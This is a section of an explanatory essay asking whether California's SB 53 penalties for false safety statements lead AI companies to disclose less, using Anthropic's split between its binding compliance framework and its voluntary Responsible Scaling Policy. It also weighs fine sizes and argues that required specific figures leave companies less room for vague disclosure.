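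### Whether liability makes companies say less

*What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, an online discussion of the law, includes the objection that saying nothing about safety is less risky for a company than making a statement that a court might find misleading. If that is right, a law that punishes false statements could lead companies to say less and leave outsiders knowing less than before.

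Anthropic's documents partly support the objection. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate compliance framework for the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. A promise that appears only in the voluntary policy is probably not part of the framework that California can punish Anthropic for breaking. (A false claim to be keeping that promise might still be illegal, because the ban on false statements covers anything a company says about managing catastrophic risk.) A company can therefore keep its more ambitious promises out of the binding document by making them in a voluntary one.

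Less than two months after California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic removed the automatic pause from its voluntary policy. The timing fits the objection, but the case for it is weaker because the voluntary policy was separate from the binding framework, so a promise in it carried less legal risk. Anthropic also gave a different reason for the change, saying that a careful company would fall behind if it paused alone. It had already narrowed its security standard in May 2025, more than four months before the governor signed the law.

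Companies made vague promises, including the White House and Seoul commitments, long before they faced penalties for false statements. Liability may have made some later wording more cautious, but it can't have caused the original vagueness.

The size of the fine also affects what an honest company is willing to say. If the company thinks there is a 5% chance that a court will wrongly find one of its statements misleading, a $1 million fine adds an expected cost of $50,000, which is trivial for a company that spends billions. A $1.5 billion fine would add $75 million, and the company's lawyers would start cutting statements like that one. The threat of a shareholder lawsuit probably affects wording more than SB 53 does.

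Lawmakers can limit this effect by deciding what companies have to state. A company that must describe its "approach" can answer in general language. It has very little room to do so if a form requires it to state how many people can copy the weights, or how many GPU-hours went to safety research last quarter under a fixed definition. The company could still dispute the definition or give a false number, but it could not avoid the question by writing less, and an inspector would have a specific number to check.
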